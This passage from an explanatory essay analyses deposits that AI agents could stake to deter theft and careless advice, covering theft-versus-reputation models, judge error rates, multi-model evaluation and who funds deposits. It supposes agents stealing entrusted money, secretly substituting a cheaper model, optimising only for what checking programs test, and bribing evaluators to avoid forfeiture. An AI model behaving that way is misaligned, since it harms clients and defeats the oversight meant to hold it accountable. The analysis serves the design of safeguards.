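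The agent could save money by using one deposit to back 1,000 returns, but it could lose the deposit only once. The chance that the judge detects at least one error is about 86% if the agent checks every return and almost 100% if it checks none. Checking them all would cost the agent $200,000 and reduce its loss from forfeiture by only about $4,500 on average. Deposits therefore have to grow with the number of clients, which would be very expensive for a chatbot with millions of clients.

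### When a good record makes theft pay

An agent that handles clients' money could also steal it. Gatta and colleagues study when fear of losing a good reputation would prevent theft, and how much a deposit would add to that deterrent. Their model uses the following quantities.

- v is the amount that clients entrust to the agent each year. It rises with the agent's average rating and the length of its record.
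- f is the fee an honest agent earns on each dollar of v.
- θ is the share of v that a dishonest agent can take.
- s is the deposit, as a share of v. The agent forfeits it by stealing.
- a is the yearly cost of tying up each dollar of the deposit.
- β is what a dollar next year is worth to the agent today.

An agent that steals has to start again with almost no record. If reputations change slowly, a better reputation makes stealing more tempting when

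θ − s > (f − as)/(1 − β).

The left side is what the agent gains by stealing one more dollar of business, minus the deposit it loses. The right side is what the agent would earn in fees on that dollar of business over all future years by staying honest, minus the cost of the deposit.

In one set of values from the researchers' simulations, the agent can steal 70% of what clients entrust to it, its fee is 6%, and β is 0.9. Without a deposit, each extra dollar of business adds 70 cents to what it can steal and 60 cents to the value of its honest fees. If starting again costs $5,000 and a new identity attracts $1,000 of business a year, the agent does better by staying honest until clients entrust it with about $44,600 a year, and better by stealing after that. A 20% deposit, with a at 3%, lowers the gain from stealing to 50 cents per extra dollar and the value of honest fees to 54 cents, so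 the agent never gains by stealing, however much business it has.

If the agent without a deposit lost nothing by starting again, it would gain by stealing even when it had very little business. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick showed in 2001 that easily replaced names also hurt honest people. Any newcomer might be a cheat who has dropped a bad name, so others have to treat every newcomer with suspicion until it has earned their trust. They considered an entry fee, which would let people trust newcomers at once but would keep out those who could not afford it. A deposit is like an entry fee that honest agents get back, but an agent with no money still cannot pay it.

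Gatta and colleagues find that large deposits burden honest agents too. If tying up money is expensive enough, a larger deposit can even make an agent with a lot of business more tempted to steal, although honest agents won't start stealing as long as their fees cover that cost. Honest agents also put no more effort into their work when the required deposit rises, and may put in less.

The tax agent, by contrast, took more care once its deposit was large enough. The results differ because agents in the model forfeit the deposit only for stealing, while careless work lowers their ratings. A larger deposit makes each dollar of business less profitable, so agents have less reason to work for a good rating. A deposit meant to prevent theft could therefore make advice slightly worse, unless agents could also lose it for careless mistakes.

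### Deciding whether the advice was bad

To slash a deposit for careless advice, someone has to recognise the carelessness, which is what the client could not do in the first place. A judge may also reject good work. Suppose the judge rejects a share d of the returns that contain an error and a share w of those that don't. An agent that has deposited D then buys the check only when

0.03 × (d − w) × D > 200.

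The table keeps d at 20%, as before.

| Good returns the judge rejects | Deposit needed | Careful agent's average loss per return |
|---|---|---|
| None | $33,300 | $67 |
| 1% | $35,100 | $420 |
| 5% | $44,400 | $2,290 |
| 10% | $66,700 | $6,730 |
| 20% | No deposit is large enough | |

In the last row, the judge rejects good and bad returns equally often, so checking makes no difference to the agent's chance of losing its deposit. But the scheme becomes impractical at much lower error rates. If the judge wrongly rejects one good return in 20, a careful agent has to charge each client an extra $2,290 to cover its losses. Clients as a group would get this back if the contract paid them the forfeited deposits, but each client would be paying the extra for only a small chance of a payout.

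For some jobs, a program can judge the result with almost no mistakes, such as confirming that an agent exchanged $1,000 for euros at the agreed rate. In *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy*, Baxi (2026) designs a market in which every contract has a reward, a penalty and a program that verifies the result. The market therefore excludes strategic reasoning without a well-defined objective, and would probably exclude advice on whether to settle a lawsuit or have a knee operation.

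A program can still check parts of such advice, such as whether the cases in a legal brief exist or whether a health chatbot asked about other medicines before it recommended ibuprofen. A deposit that depended on these checks could prevent some serious mistakes. But it would also give the agent a reason to concentrate on what the program checks, and a brief that cites only real cases can still make a hopeless argument.

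One of the checks in ERC-8004 is to run the job again. This could reveal that an agent used a cheaper model than the one promised. It is much less useful for finding bad advice, because a second copy of the same model will probably make the same mistake.

Judging work with several different models might catch more errors, but someone has to decide what happens when they disagree. A developer on the *ERC-8183* forum described a trial in which three AI models judged one piece of work. Two approved it and the third found too little evidence. The service rejected the work because the models' agreement fell below its threshold. An agent that had put down a deposit could have lost it even though most of the judges approved the work.

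Human experts could judge advice better, but they are expensive and sometimes disagree, as the reviewers of malpractice claims did. Those reviewers spent 1.6 hours on each claim. An accountant who spent that long on a tax return would charge $240 at $150 an hour, which is more than the check.

The evaluator who judges an agent's work also needs a reason to be honest. An agent about to lose $33,300 might offer the evaluator $20,000 for a favourable verdict. A contributor to the *ERC-8183* forum argues that evaluators should stake money too, and that the system should assign them partly at random so that clients can't choose a friendly one. Someone would then have to judge the evaluators. If one corrupt verdict in five were caught, an evaluator would need more than $100,000 at stake for the expected loss to exceed the $20,000 bribe.

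### Whose money the agent would lose

An AI agent that starts with nothing needs somebody else, most obviously its operator, to fund its deposit. If the contract slashes the deposit, the operator loses $33,300 and the agent carries on as before. The deposit is then a pass-through stake that the operator pays in advance. It can still improve the advice, because it gives the operator a reason to test several agents, choose a careful one or pay for the $200 check. That reason is much weaker if the operator borrowed the deposit from investors and does not have to repay it if the contract slashes it.

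Clients also pay for the deposit, because the price of a return has to cover the $67 that a careful agent loses on average. If forfeited deposits go to the clients whose returns were wrong, that $67 works like an insurance premium. About one client in 500 receives $33,300, which is $16,700 less than her $50,000 loss. For each client who is compensated, four others suffer the same loss and get nothing because the judge missed the error.

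An agent could eventually earn enough to fund its own deposit, but the experiments with fines give only mixed evidence that the threat of losing it would make the agent more careful.

Deposits are most useful when the operator is anonymous or nearly broke, because the client could not collect from such an operator in court. A deposit helps less when the operator is a large company that could easily pay $50,000 anyway. The client's main difficulty then is proving that the advice was bad, and she would have to prove the same thing to claim a deposit.
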